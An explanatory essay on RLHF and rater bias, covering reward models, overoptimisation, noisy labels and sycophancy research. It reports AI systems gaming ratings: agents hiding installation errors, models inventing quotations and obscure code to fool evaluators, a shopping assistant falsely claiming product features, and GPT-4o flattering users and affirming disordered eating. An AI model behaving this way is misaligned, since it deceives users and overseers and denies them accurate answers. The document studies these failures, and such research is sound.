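# Human feedback on questions beyond human judgement, and the effect of rater bias on AI models

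## How human ratings train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI models on people's judgements of their answers. Developers use it because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an open question, but most people can pick the better of two answers. The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) traces today's standard version to a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and others. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI applied it to summaries of Reddit posts in 2020 and to general instructions in 2022, with the InstructGPT models. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, a model over a hundred times its size.

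The method depends on the raters' judgement. If raters cannot tell whether an answer is correct, or if they share a preference unrelated to correctness, training can pass their mistakes or that preference on to the model.

### One prompt, two answers

Developers start with a model that has already learned from web text and, usually, from some sample answers written by people. They give it a prompt, such as "Can I put a frozen glass dish straight into a hot oven?", and it produces two answers. Answer A is short and correct: no, the sudden heat can crack the glass, so let the dish thaw first. Answer B is a cheerful yes, with a temperature, a tip about foil and fifteen extra minutes of cooking time. A rater, a person who compares or scores such answers for training, reads both and picks one.

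The preference data consists of many such choices. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 hired contractors ranked answers for InstructGPT, four to nine at a time. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs. The raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

Developers then train a second network, the reward model, on the preference data. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, the reward. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 links the rewards r(A) and r(B) to the raters' choices:

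P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives A a reward of 1.5 and B a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference affects the prediction, so a reward of 1.5 has no meaning by itself. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible by minimising −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the rater's choice. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B.

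From here on the reward model stands in for the raters. The model in training (researchers call it the policy, and treat it as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt) writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards answers with high scores. Leaving out an optional extra term, Ouyang and colleagues maximised the average, over prompts x and answers y, of

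r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where π is the policy, π₀ is the model it started from, and β sets the strength of a penalty for moving away from that starting model. If training makes an answer ten times as likely as before, the logarithm is 2.3, and at β = 0.1 the policy pays 0.23 of reward each time it gives that answer. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another.

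*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives the ideal solution, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If the starting model gave A and B equally often, a reward difference of 1 makes A about 7 times as likely as B at β = 0.5, and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1. So a preference that more than a quarter of raters did not share can end up in practically every answer. Real training does not fully reach this solution, but it shifts the probabilities in the same direction.

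The penalty is there because reward models fail on text unlike anything the raters saw. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, which describes work from 2020, gives an example from a policy trained too far towards maximising its reward. The policy's summary of a post by a man wondering whether to take up gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby".

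### Wanted, approved, predicted

Much confusion about RLHF comes from mixing up three quantities: what people really want from the answer (here, true advice and an unbroken dish), what raters approve by clicking on it, and what the reward model predicts they would approve. Training raises the prediction directly, and raises the other two only to the extent that they correlate with it. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing better at what it was meant to measure.

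The gap between a reward model's predictions and raters' approval has been studied more, because researchers can reproduce it in a laboratory. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and optimised against those. As optimisation continued, the small model's score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell. When they picked the best of n sampled answers, the gold score followed d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants. That curve peaks at d = a/2b. In their reinforcement learning runs, the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and did not measurably improve the gold score beyond that, though they warned that this might depend on their settings.

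More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence allowed or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. When the number of comparisons is the limit, increasing it from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the gain by only about a quarter.

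In both experiments, though, the gold model supplies the ratings and also defines success, so neither can measure the gap between what raters approve and what people want. As an example of that gap, Casper and colleagues cite a robotic hand that researchers trained to grasp an object, using ratings of flat images. The hand learned to move into the line of sight between the rater and the object. Raters would spot the gymnastics gibberish at once, but they rewarded this failure because on the screen it looked the same as reaching for the object. More ratings of the same images would have reinforced the behaviour.

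Approval can mislead even when raters report it honestly. Casper and colleagues imagine two kinds of answer. Raters always value the first at 1. They value the second at 10 when they see its point, which happens 40% of the time, and at 0 when they miss it. The second averages 4 but loses 60% of comparisons, because a comparison records only which answer won, not by how much.

Human ratings reflect the preferences of particular people. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says InstructGPT learned the preferences of its raters and the researchers who instructed them, with some influence from customers.

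### Random errors and shared leanings

Suppose that 70 of every 100 raters would pick A if they judged the oven answers carefully. If one rater in five clicks the wrong button by accident, A keeps 56 of its 70 votes and gains 6 of B's 30, for a total of 62. A still leads, but by less. Chance could reverse that lead with ten ratings, but with a thousand the margin of error is about three percentage points, so A wins.

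Now suppose nobody misclicks, but two in five of the raters who would have picked A choose B because it is longer and friendlier. A is left with 42 votes. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A's reward minus B's is 0.85 with careful raters, 0.49 with the misclicks and −0.32 with this shared taste for longer, friendlier answers. The taste is a systematic error, meaning that it shifts many ratings in the same direction. Collecting more ratings does not remove it and only makes B's lead more certain.

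Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels support the idea that random rating errors do little harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that reward models trained with 25%, 50% and 75% of their labels randomised still ranked answers correctly 80%, 76% and 72% of the time, respectively, on a standard test where guessing gives 50%. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had to flip between a sixth and a third of labels at random to halve the average reward difference.

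Real errors are unlikely to be so evenly spread. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preference data, are noisy, and notes that raters disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. Some of this may be taste rather than error, since an answer that one reader finds detailed may seem long-winded to another. It matters a great deal which pairs are mislabelled. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs that were hardest to tell apart, the training signal nearly vanished, but reversing the easiest 30% left most of it intact.

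Even a small bias can affect a model if raters share it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider raters under strain, for example from reading distressing material. If a fifth of the ratings come from people whose preference has shifted by 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47 and the reward difference moves by about 0.12. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy then gives the favoured answer more than three times as often as the other. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured this effect in real raters. But OpenAI saw a similar bias in its summary project, where raters tended to like longer summaries and the models drifted to the maximum length allowed. Researchers have also formally proved when training amplifies a bias towards answers that agree with the user.

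Shared working conditions cause a separate problem by making raters' errors similar. In another of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrations, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. Together they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

### What better practice can fix

Casper and colleagues sorted the known problems with RLHF into "tractable" ones, which better RLHF practice could address, and "fundamental" ones, which need a different method or an additional safeguard.

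| Where the problem arises | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Unrepresentative, biased or malicious raters; careless mistakes; raters who see only part of the situation; skewed choice of examples | Raters cannot judge hard tasks well; models can mislead them; good feedback costs more; richer kinds of feedback are slower to collect |
| Reward model | Hard and expensive to evaluate | One function cannot capture a person's values, let alone a society's; it can generalise wrongly from correct labels; optimising it invites reward hacking |
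| Policy | Unstable training; adversarial attacks; biases from the starting model; loss of variety | Can fail in use even after correct rewards; may gain from seeking power |
| Reward model and policy together | Each changes the data the other depends on; fresh ratings must come at the right time | (none listed) |

The survey calls a problem "tractable" if it can be fixed within RLHF and "fundamental" if the fix would no longer count as RLHF, so a fundamental problem may still be solvable by other means. It describes this distinction as "soft", and the distinction seems softest for biased raters. A developer can hire different people or rewrite the instructions, but only after noticing the bias, which requires either raters who lean another way or the ground truth, the correct answer known independently of the raters. On questions too hard for the raters, there may be neither, and then a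 "tractable" bias is as hard to fix as a "fundamental" one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still cites the survey for the warning that feedback data can encode raters' bias and unresolved disagreements rather than one stable human preference.

### Human ratings in 2026

The biggest change since the survey is the spread of verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check such as an answer key, a unit test for code or a proof checker. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) calls training on these rewards the method of choice for drawing out reasoning in language models. The check itself doesn't depend on a rater's taste, but *RubricHub* (2026) points out that it needs a task with a clear ground truth. Human judgement is therefore left with the tasks where a rater's mistake is hardest to catch.

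On those tasks, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026), developers rely mainly on preferences and on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an answer should meet. Often an AI model gives the ratings in place of a person, which is known as AI feedback. Plesner and colleagues trained small models on medical, legal and financial tasks with a range of AI graders, and found that cheap graders often did nearly as well as the best, though very weak ones could do harm. They judged the results by the verdicts of three leading AI models. Two human experts found no mistakes in 50 of one model's verdicts, but this was a small check, and the study could not have detected any bias that the graders shared with the three models. Using an AI model as the judge therefore does not close the gap between the answers a judge approves and the answers that are wanted.

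Chat applications also collect ratings from their users, who give an answer a thumbs up or down or pick the better of two answers, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026 version). Some developers train on these ratings, while others only use them to compare models. Users have no rating instructions and have often asked because they did not know the answer. Lambert reports that paid professionals still produce the preference data for the most popular models, and that even a small contract can cost around $500,000. OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 lists information from users, human trainers and researchers among the training data. According to Lambert, it is not known how much of the latest models' preference data comes from people and how much from AI, so outsiders can seldom tell whose preferences a given model was trained on.

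## Raters who cannot check the answer, and a disputed experiment

In 2017, OpenAI researchers described a simulated robotic hand that learned to hover between a ball and its raters, though nobody had set out to train it to deceive them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites it as an early case of feedback that went wrong because raters held a false belief about what the AI had done.

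A second camera would have exposed the trick. A similar check is harder to arrange when an AI agent reads dozens of web pages or runs hundreds of commands before answering, because someone has to review them all. Raters may see only the answer and perhaps a log.

### Ratings based on part of the story

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what RLHF teaches a policy when raters see only part of what it did. They assume that a rater uses the visible part to form a belief about what really happened, then judges the episode by its expected value under that belief (its apparent value). Training then favours episodes with a high apparent value, whatever their true value. The difference between the two values is the amount by which the rater has overestimated or underestimated the episode.

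They use these errors to define two ways in which training can go wrong, both measured against the policy with the highest true value. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it makes raters overestimate more on average than that policy does and also looks better to them. It shows overjustification if it makes raters underestimate less on average but is truly worse. Neither definition requires intent, so a policy can be "deceptive" in this sense without aiming to deceive.

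In the main example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a toolkit for running calculations on graphics chips. The rater reads only the log. The agent can install CUDA normally, so that a failure leaves an error message, install it with an added instruction that discards error messages, or skip it. When the log contains nothing about CUDA, the rater cannot tell whether the agent skipped the installation or tried it, failed and hid the errors.

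An example with invented values shows how the incentive arises. A working CUDA installation is worth 8, a skipped one 0, and a failure with visible errors −5. A failure with hidden errors is worth −6, because the user does not know that anything needs fixing. An attempted installation works half the time. The rater thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or a skipped installation, and so values it at −3.

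| What the agent does | True value, on average | Value to the rater, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Installs CUDA with normal logging | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides any errors | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Skips CUDA | 0 | −3.0 |

Normal logging is the best choice, but hiding errors looks best to the rater, because the agent swaps a failure with a penalty of 5 for a silent log with a penalty of only 3. Training on these ratings would produce an agent that hides its errors, a behaviour called deceptive inflation. With these values, hiding errors stops looking best only when the rater is more than 83% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. In Lang and colleagues' own simulations, the agent switched to normal logging at exactly the level of suspicion that their formula predicted.

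Suspicious raters cause a different problem, called overjustification. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten, so that skipping it is best, and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The rater then gives −5.4 to an agent that skips CUDA, and an average of −3.7 to one that tries to install it with normal logging. Training would teach the agent to attempt an installation that usually fails, just to leave a log that the rater trusts. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work in detail, so that the supervisor is well informed but there is no time to plan what to do next.

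They proved that at least one of these two faults must appear if no policy both looks best and is truly best. A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises the apparent value and lowers the true value. The difference between them therefore grows, which can happen only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls.

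The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, observations that depend only on what happened, and raters whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Real raters are less consistent, and Lang and colleagues expect the problem to be at least as bad in practice. They also note an exception, which is that a rater who knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly would give correct feedback on average, even without looking at anything. Raters are seldom in that position because the policy keeps changing during training.

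### Correcting for what the rater believed

If developers knew what a rater believed, they could apply the feedback to the behaviour the rater thought they saw instead of the actual behaviour. For example, if a rater approved of the hovering hand because it seemed to hold the ball, developers could treat that as approval of holding the ball.

Lang and Forré developed this idea in 2025. They describe a rater as judging a few features, each with a strength and a value, because people do not hold beliefs about every detail of what a machine did. Suppose two features matter in the videos of the hand, a firm grasp and smooth movement. In one video the rater believes both are present and gives a score of 5. In another the rater sees only smooth movement and gives 1. Smooth movement must then be worth 1 and a firm grasp 4. If the hand in the first video was really hovering, the developers can correct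 its score from 5 to 1.

The calculation fails if the rater thinks the two features occur together in every video, because the scores then give only the sum of their values. Lang and Forré proved that feedback is enough to determine the features' values when the rater's beliefs across all the observations are varied enough to cover every combination of features that can really occur.

The earlier CUDA example shows what can go wrong otherwise. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, so ratings reveal only the average value of the two cases. Suppose the rater thinks the cases equally likely and values the log at 8. Both cases may be worth 8, or a success with error messages left on may be worth 0 and one with them switched off 16. No amount of feedback can rule out the second possibility, and an agent that learned those values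 would still hide its errors.

Lang and colleagues tried the correction on four tiny simulated cases in which standard RLHF had failed to find the best policy. It found the best policy in three. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because the ratings were not enough to determine the answer. In the fourth case, the agent kept hiding errors. They also proved that small mistakes about the rater's beliefs do only limited damage, provided the ratings would be enough to determine the answer if those beliefs were known exactly.

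Their simulated raters had beliefs that the experimenters had written down in advance. Nobody has such a list for real people, or even a list of the features those people care about. Lang and Forré therefore propose a looser kind of model, which does not have to match the rater's thinking as long as it can express everything the rater might value or believe. They suggest building one from the internal workings of a large AI model, but present this idea as preliminary and ran no experiments on it.

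### Three minutes for a long story

All of this concerns idealised raters. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used real people to test whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to spot. It measured correctness, approval and training reward separately.

Wen and colleagues needed tasks with known correct answers, and chose two datasets. QuALITY is a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, which average about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Groups of three to five readers with no time limit had established the correct choices. For each question, Wen and colleagues kept only the correct choice and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. APPS is a set of programming problems, each with a reference solution and an average of 34 automatic tests. A program counted as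 correct if it passed all the tests for its problem.

For the reading task, they trained Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, in two separate runs with different reward models. One was a task-specific reward model trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments in earlier debate experiments on QuALITY. The other was a general reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter prompts and compare the answers of two models.

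For the coding task, Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to train a reward model. People checking programs in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest APPS tests. Passing these tests had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between one person's verdicts and another's.

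They then recruited people to check the results. For the reading task, 35 evaluators, all native English speakers and many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could see the passage, but reading its 5,000 tokens at an ordinary pace would take about 15 minutes. For the coding task, 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes for each program, and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. They earned more for correct verdicts and never saw the same question twice. The researchers used these verdicts only to measure the models, not to train them.

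The table gives results for 250 questions from each task. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct, counted only on questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
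| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Coding, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training the models barely changed their correctness in any of the three runs, but people approved of them more often afterwards. Evaluators had only two answers to choose from, so random guessing would have given an error rate of 50%. Their error rate after the training was 58.5%, so the arguments were misleading them. Error rates were already above 40% before the training, which suggests that three minutes was too short to judge even the original model's clumsier arguments.

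Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations for the increase in errors. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two reading runs and for 90% in the coding run, so the increase did not come from a few gullible people. The evaluators also kept up their effort, using the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model's answers improved, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

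They also looked at how the trained models had won approval. Both the original and the trained reading model invented quotations, but the trained model's were more convincing. When it argued for a wrong answer about open-access publishing, it quoted made-up figures for the benefit to the British economy, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Its arguments were also more consistent, whereas the original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other.

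The trained coding model wrote tangled programs with fewer functions, so evaluators relied on running tests instead of reading the code. In one example, the trained model's incorrect program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The original model's program was also incorrect, but its error was easy to find, and it passed 58.3% of the official tests.

The researchers said their study covered only two kinds of task, and that its evaluators were of similar ability and could only judge an answer right or wrong. Another team found further limits of the experiment when it examined the code.

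### What the models could not see

Wen and colleagues published the paper at ICLR 2025 as evidence of the unintended effects of ordinary RLHF. They contrasted it with studies in which researchers deliberately build a misleading model. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had meant to extend the work, but found faults that they thought undermined its claim about ordinary RLHF. Their re-examination, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, was part of the ICLR 2026 programme.

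They began by repeating the reading run with the general reward model and, like the original team, saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. But about 98% of the trained model's answers were the same letter, A in some runs and B in others. Even before RLHF, the original team's starting model had chosen B 88.5% of the time. A model that reads the story and tries to answer would not favour one letter so heavily.

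The cause was in the training code, which cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge whether the remaining text was enough to determine the answer. GPT-4o classified the text as insufficient for 86 to 88% of the examples. It can make mistakes in this task, but it answered 92 to 95% of the questions correctly when given the whole story. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

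These faults matter because they prevent the policy from earning reward by becoming more accurate. A policy that cannot find the right answer can improve only its argument, however well its training works, and the reward model had only the argument to judge. In such a set-up, anyone should expect approval to rise while accuracy stays flat.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the training run by giving both models the full story, replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and having the policy reason before answering. Training with the same kind of reward that had seemed to make the model more persuasive now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, where guessing gives 50%. The training curve in their appendix runs from 36% to 70%, with an early dip while the model learned the required format.

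They also put the missing-text faults back while keeping the newer model and the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which confirms that access to the story made most of the difference to learning. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which is hard to reconcile with their summary, where they blame the reward hacking "entirely" on the missing text. The newer model or the added reasoning must also have played a part, but they did not have the computing time to find out which. Whether this run shows reward hacking also depends on the definition. They counted it only when accuracy fell, but if it means raising the reward without getting better at the task, this run still shows it.

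The critics' evidence is also limited because they repaired only one of the three runs, and no new evaluators checked the repaired model's answers. The repaired model was more accurate, but it is unknown how convincing its remaining mistakes would be. In the coding task, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But the critics did not repair that run, and said they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of its effect. Their criticism therefore weakens the coding result less than the rest of the original study.

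They also accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and that training on users' ratings has already led products to do so, for example through sycophancy. But they doubt that the experiment shows how often this happens when developers train on ratings from hired people instead.

The original authors replied that many companies lack the computing power for long texts, and that widely used training software cuts texts in the same way. They said they had kept the story out of the reward model's input on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. They consider intention a matter of degree and stand by their description of the result as unintended deception.

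This reply is somewhat convincing about the reward model, since human raters often cannot check an answer against its source. The people in the earlier debate experiments did not have the whole story either, though Chandna and colleagues point out that they had other information to judge by. But the reply does not justify cutting the story for the policy, because doing so does not imitate any weakness of human raters. The published paper did not mention cutting the story for either model.

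The trained models did mislead the evaluators, but on the reading task the experiment shows this only for models that usually had no way to work out the right answer. Models face this situation in practice, because people ask them questions they cannot answer. The CUDA example is different because the agent has full information and the rater does not. Neither team tested the equivalent setup on the reading task, in which the policy is given the story and the reward model is not.

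### Who rated the shopping assistant

A later paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), appears to fill the gap. Its title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech made without regard for whether it is true. The researchers studied an AI shopping assistant that can see the features of three products, while the customer sees only the prices and asks for a particular feature. In one example, the customer wanted a microwave with a quick-start button. Two of the microwaves had the button, but the product data had no information about the button for the third, which was the cheapest. Before RLHF, the assistant told the customer this. Afterwards, it claimed that all three had the button and recommended the cheapest.

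This was typical. When a product lacked the feature, the share of answers claiming it had the feature rose from 11.8% before RLHF to 67.9% after. When the data did not show whether the product had the feature, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. These figures are for Llama-3-8B, and those for the older Llama-2-7B were similar.

After RLHF, the assistant still seemed to track the facts but often told customers something else. Liang and colleagues asked the model directly whether each product had the feature, and compared the probability it gave to "yes" with its answer to the customer. The two were much more weakly related after RLHF. They conclude that the model had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. More than 80% of its answers received the top satisfaction score, a 48% increase.

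But the satisfaction scores in *Machine Bullshit* came from an unspecified "evaluator", not from customers. Its two studies with people, of 1,200 and 300 participants, asked only whether answers contained bullshit or whether an AI judge had labelled them correctly. The trained models came from *RLHS*, an earlier paper by much the same team (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). In that paper, a larger AI model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shoppers and provided the training ratings by comparing two conversations and picking the one with the better service. What both papers call RLHF was therefore training on AI feedback.

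*RLHS* included a study in which 200 people talked to a shopping assistant, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature they needed, and everyone rated the service again. For the assistant trained on immediate ratings, average satisfaction fell from 3.74 to 2.65, and the regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64%. The study did not include the model from before training, so it cannot show that training made the assistant more misleading to people.

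It did include a second assistant, which Liang and colleagues had trained on ratings given after the simulated shopper saw a simulated outcome. People rated this assistant 3.69 at first and 3.71 once they knew the outcome, and the regret rate was 23%.

People rated the two assistants almost equally (3.74 and 3.69) until they learned what they had bought, although one had served them far worse. A developer who collected only the immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the more honest assistant. This makes it plausible that real shoppers' ratings would have trained the same fault into the model. The evidence is indirect, however, because neither paper trained an assistant on real people's ratings and then measured whether it misled them more than before.

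### Missing information and missing ability

The shoppers knew what they wanted and could judge a microwave once they knew whether it had the button, but they lacked that information. *RLHS* supplies it by using an AI model to simulate what happens after the purchase and showing the rater the outcome before they score the conversation. The simulation does not depend on the assistant's promises, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating. Similarly, a full log would help the rater of the CUDA installation, and a second camera would help the raters of the robotic hand.

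The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' reading task had the whole story but not enough time to read it. Readers without a time limit had agreed on the correct answers, so the questions were not too hard for people in general. More time, or fewer and better-paid judgements, might have removed much of the problem. The study did not test this, because every evaluator had the same time limit.

Some raters have all the relevant information and unlimited time, but still cannot tell whether an answer is right. Lang and Forré give the example of an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture. A rater without the necessary training can read every line and miss the flaw. More information does not help, and there may be no later outcome, such as a microwave turning out to be unsuitable, to reveal the mistake.

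Lang and Forré's equations treat both kinds of rater alike because each has a false belief about the answer. However, the correction requires the true features of each answer as well as the rater's beliefs about them. Another camera can supply the true features for the robotic hand, but correcting the feedback on the proof requires knowing whether the proof is correct, which is what the rater was supposed to find out.

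## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and raters' liking for agreement

Raters may also prefer a wrong answer because it agrees with the user, who is sometimes the rater. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. OpenAI released the update in April 2025 and withdrew it within days.

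### Five days in April

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

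OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats an example from Bloomberg. A user pretending to have an eating disorder wrote about embracing hunger pangs and dizziness, and asked for affirmations to celebrate them. ChatGPT offered lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

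OpenAI first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a more detailed explanation on 2 May. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, for such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

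To take an invented example, suppose the main signal scores an honest correction 1 point above a flattering answer, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 3 points above the correction. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the total weight, the correction leads by 0.2. At 30%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, although neither signal's scores have changed.

OpenAI called its account an early assessment and gave no results for the same update without the thumbs signal, so how much the signal contributed is unknown. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who worked on InstructGPT, noted that this was the first time the company had added a reward based on thumbs data. In comments quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, he called including thumbs-up data "risky".

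OpenAI's pre-launch checks also missed the problem. The company gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used it. The users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead with the launch. The user trial was poorly suited to catching this fault because it measured users' approval, which the new reward had trained the model to win. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when users' ratings look good.

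### Paid raters who did not hold the belief

A person who clicks thumbs-up in ChatGPT is judging an answer to their own question, which may be about their essay or marriage. Paid raters usually judge answers to other people's questions. The GPT-4o incident is evidence about feedback from users, but by itself it is little evidence about feedback from paid raters.

Earlier evidence about paid raters comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The paper begins by showing that five AI assistants of the time were sycophantic. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user credited a John Donne poem to Sylvia Plath, an assistant that could name the real author still accepted the error.

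The researchers then looked for a cause in HH-RLHF, the preference data described earlier. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model using these features correctly predicted the raters' choices for about 71% of new pairs. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors that raters would prefer an answer, though no single feature changed the chance of this by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

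Sharma and colleagues ran a more direct test with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and an answer that agreed with the mistake. To make the agreeing answer persuasive, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time. Hired raters also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

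These raters were not the users who held the misconception, and they could not look anything up. Like the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' reading task, they may have chosen wrongly only because they could not tell a good argument from a bad one. The statistical analysis is better evidence that raters like agreement, because it compared answers that GPT-4 judged equally truthful.

Optimizing for these preferences did not always increase sycophancy. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, it became more likely to praise work the user liked and to repeat users' mistakes. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so its earlier training must have contributed.

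### How training multiplies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimising a reward increases or reduces agreement. They consider prompts in which the user reveals a false belief, for example by asking whether muscle can turn into fat and adding that it probably can. They classify each answer by whether it endorses the belief.

They start from the ideal solution in the first section but write the factor that multiplies each answer's starting probability as exp(βr), so their β is the reciprocal of the β used there. A larger β now means stronger training, and β = 2 corresponds to a penalty strength of 0.5.

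Let p be the share of answers that agreed with the user before training. Let M₁ be the average of exp(βr) over those answers and M₀ the average over the rest. After training, the share that agree is

p·M₁ / (p·M₁ + (1 − p)·M₀)

This is larger than p exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀. In the general form of the theorem, agreement with false beliefs grows exactly when it has a positive covariance with the exponentiated reward, exp(βr), among the starting model's answers.

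Suppose every agreeing answer earns 0.5 more reward than every correction, and β = 2. Then M₁/M₀ is e^(2 × 0.5), or about 2.72, and training multiplies the odds of agreement by that amount. A model that agreed 30% of the time before training (odds of 0.43) agrees 54% of the time afterwards (odds of 1.16). A model that agreed 2% of the time reaches only 5%.

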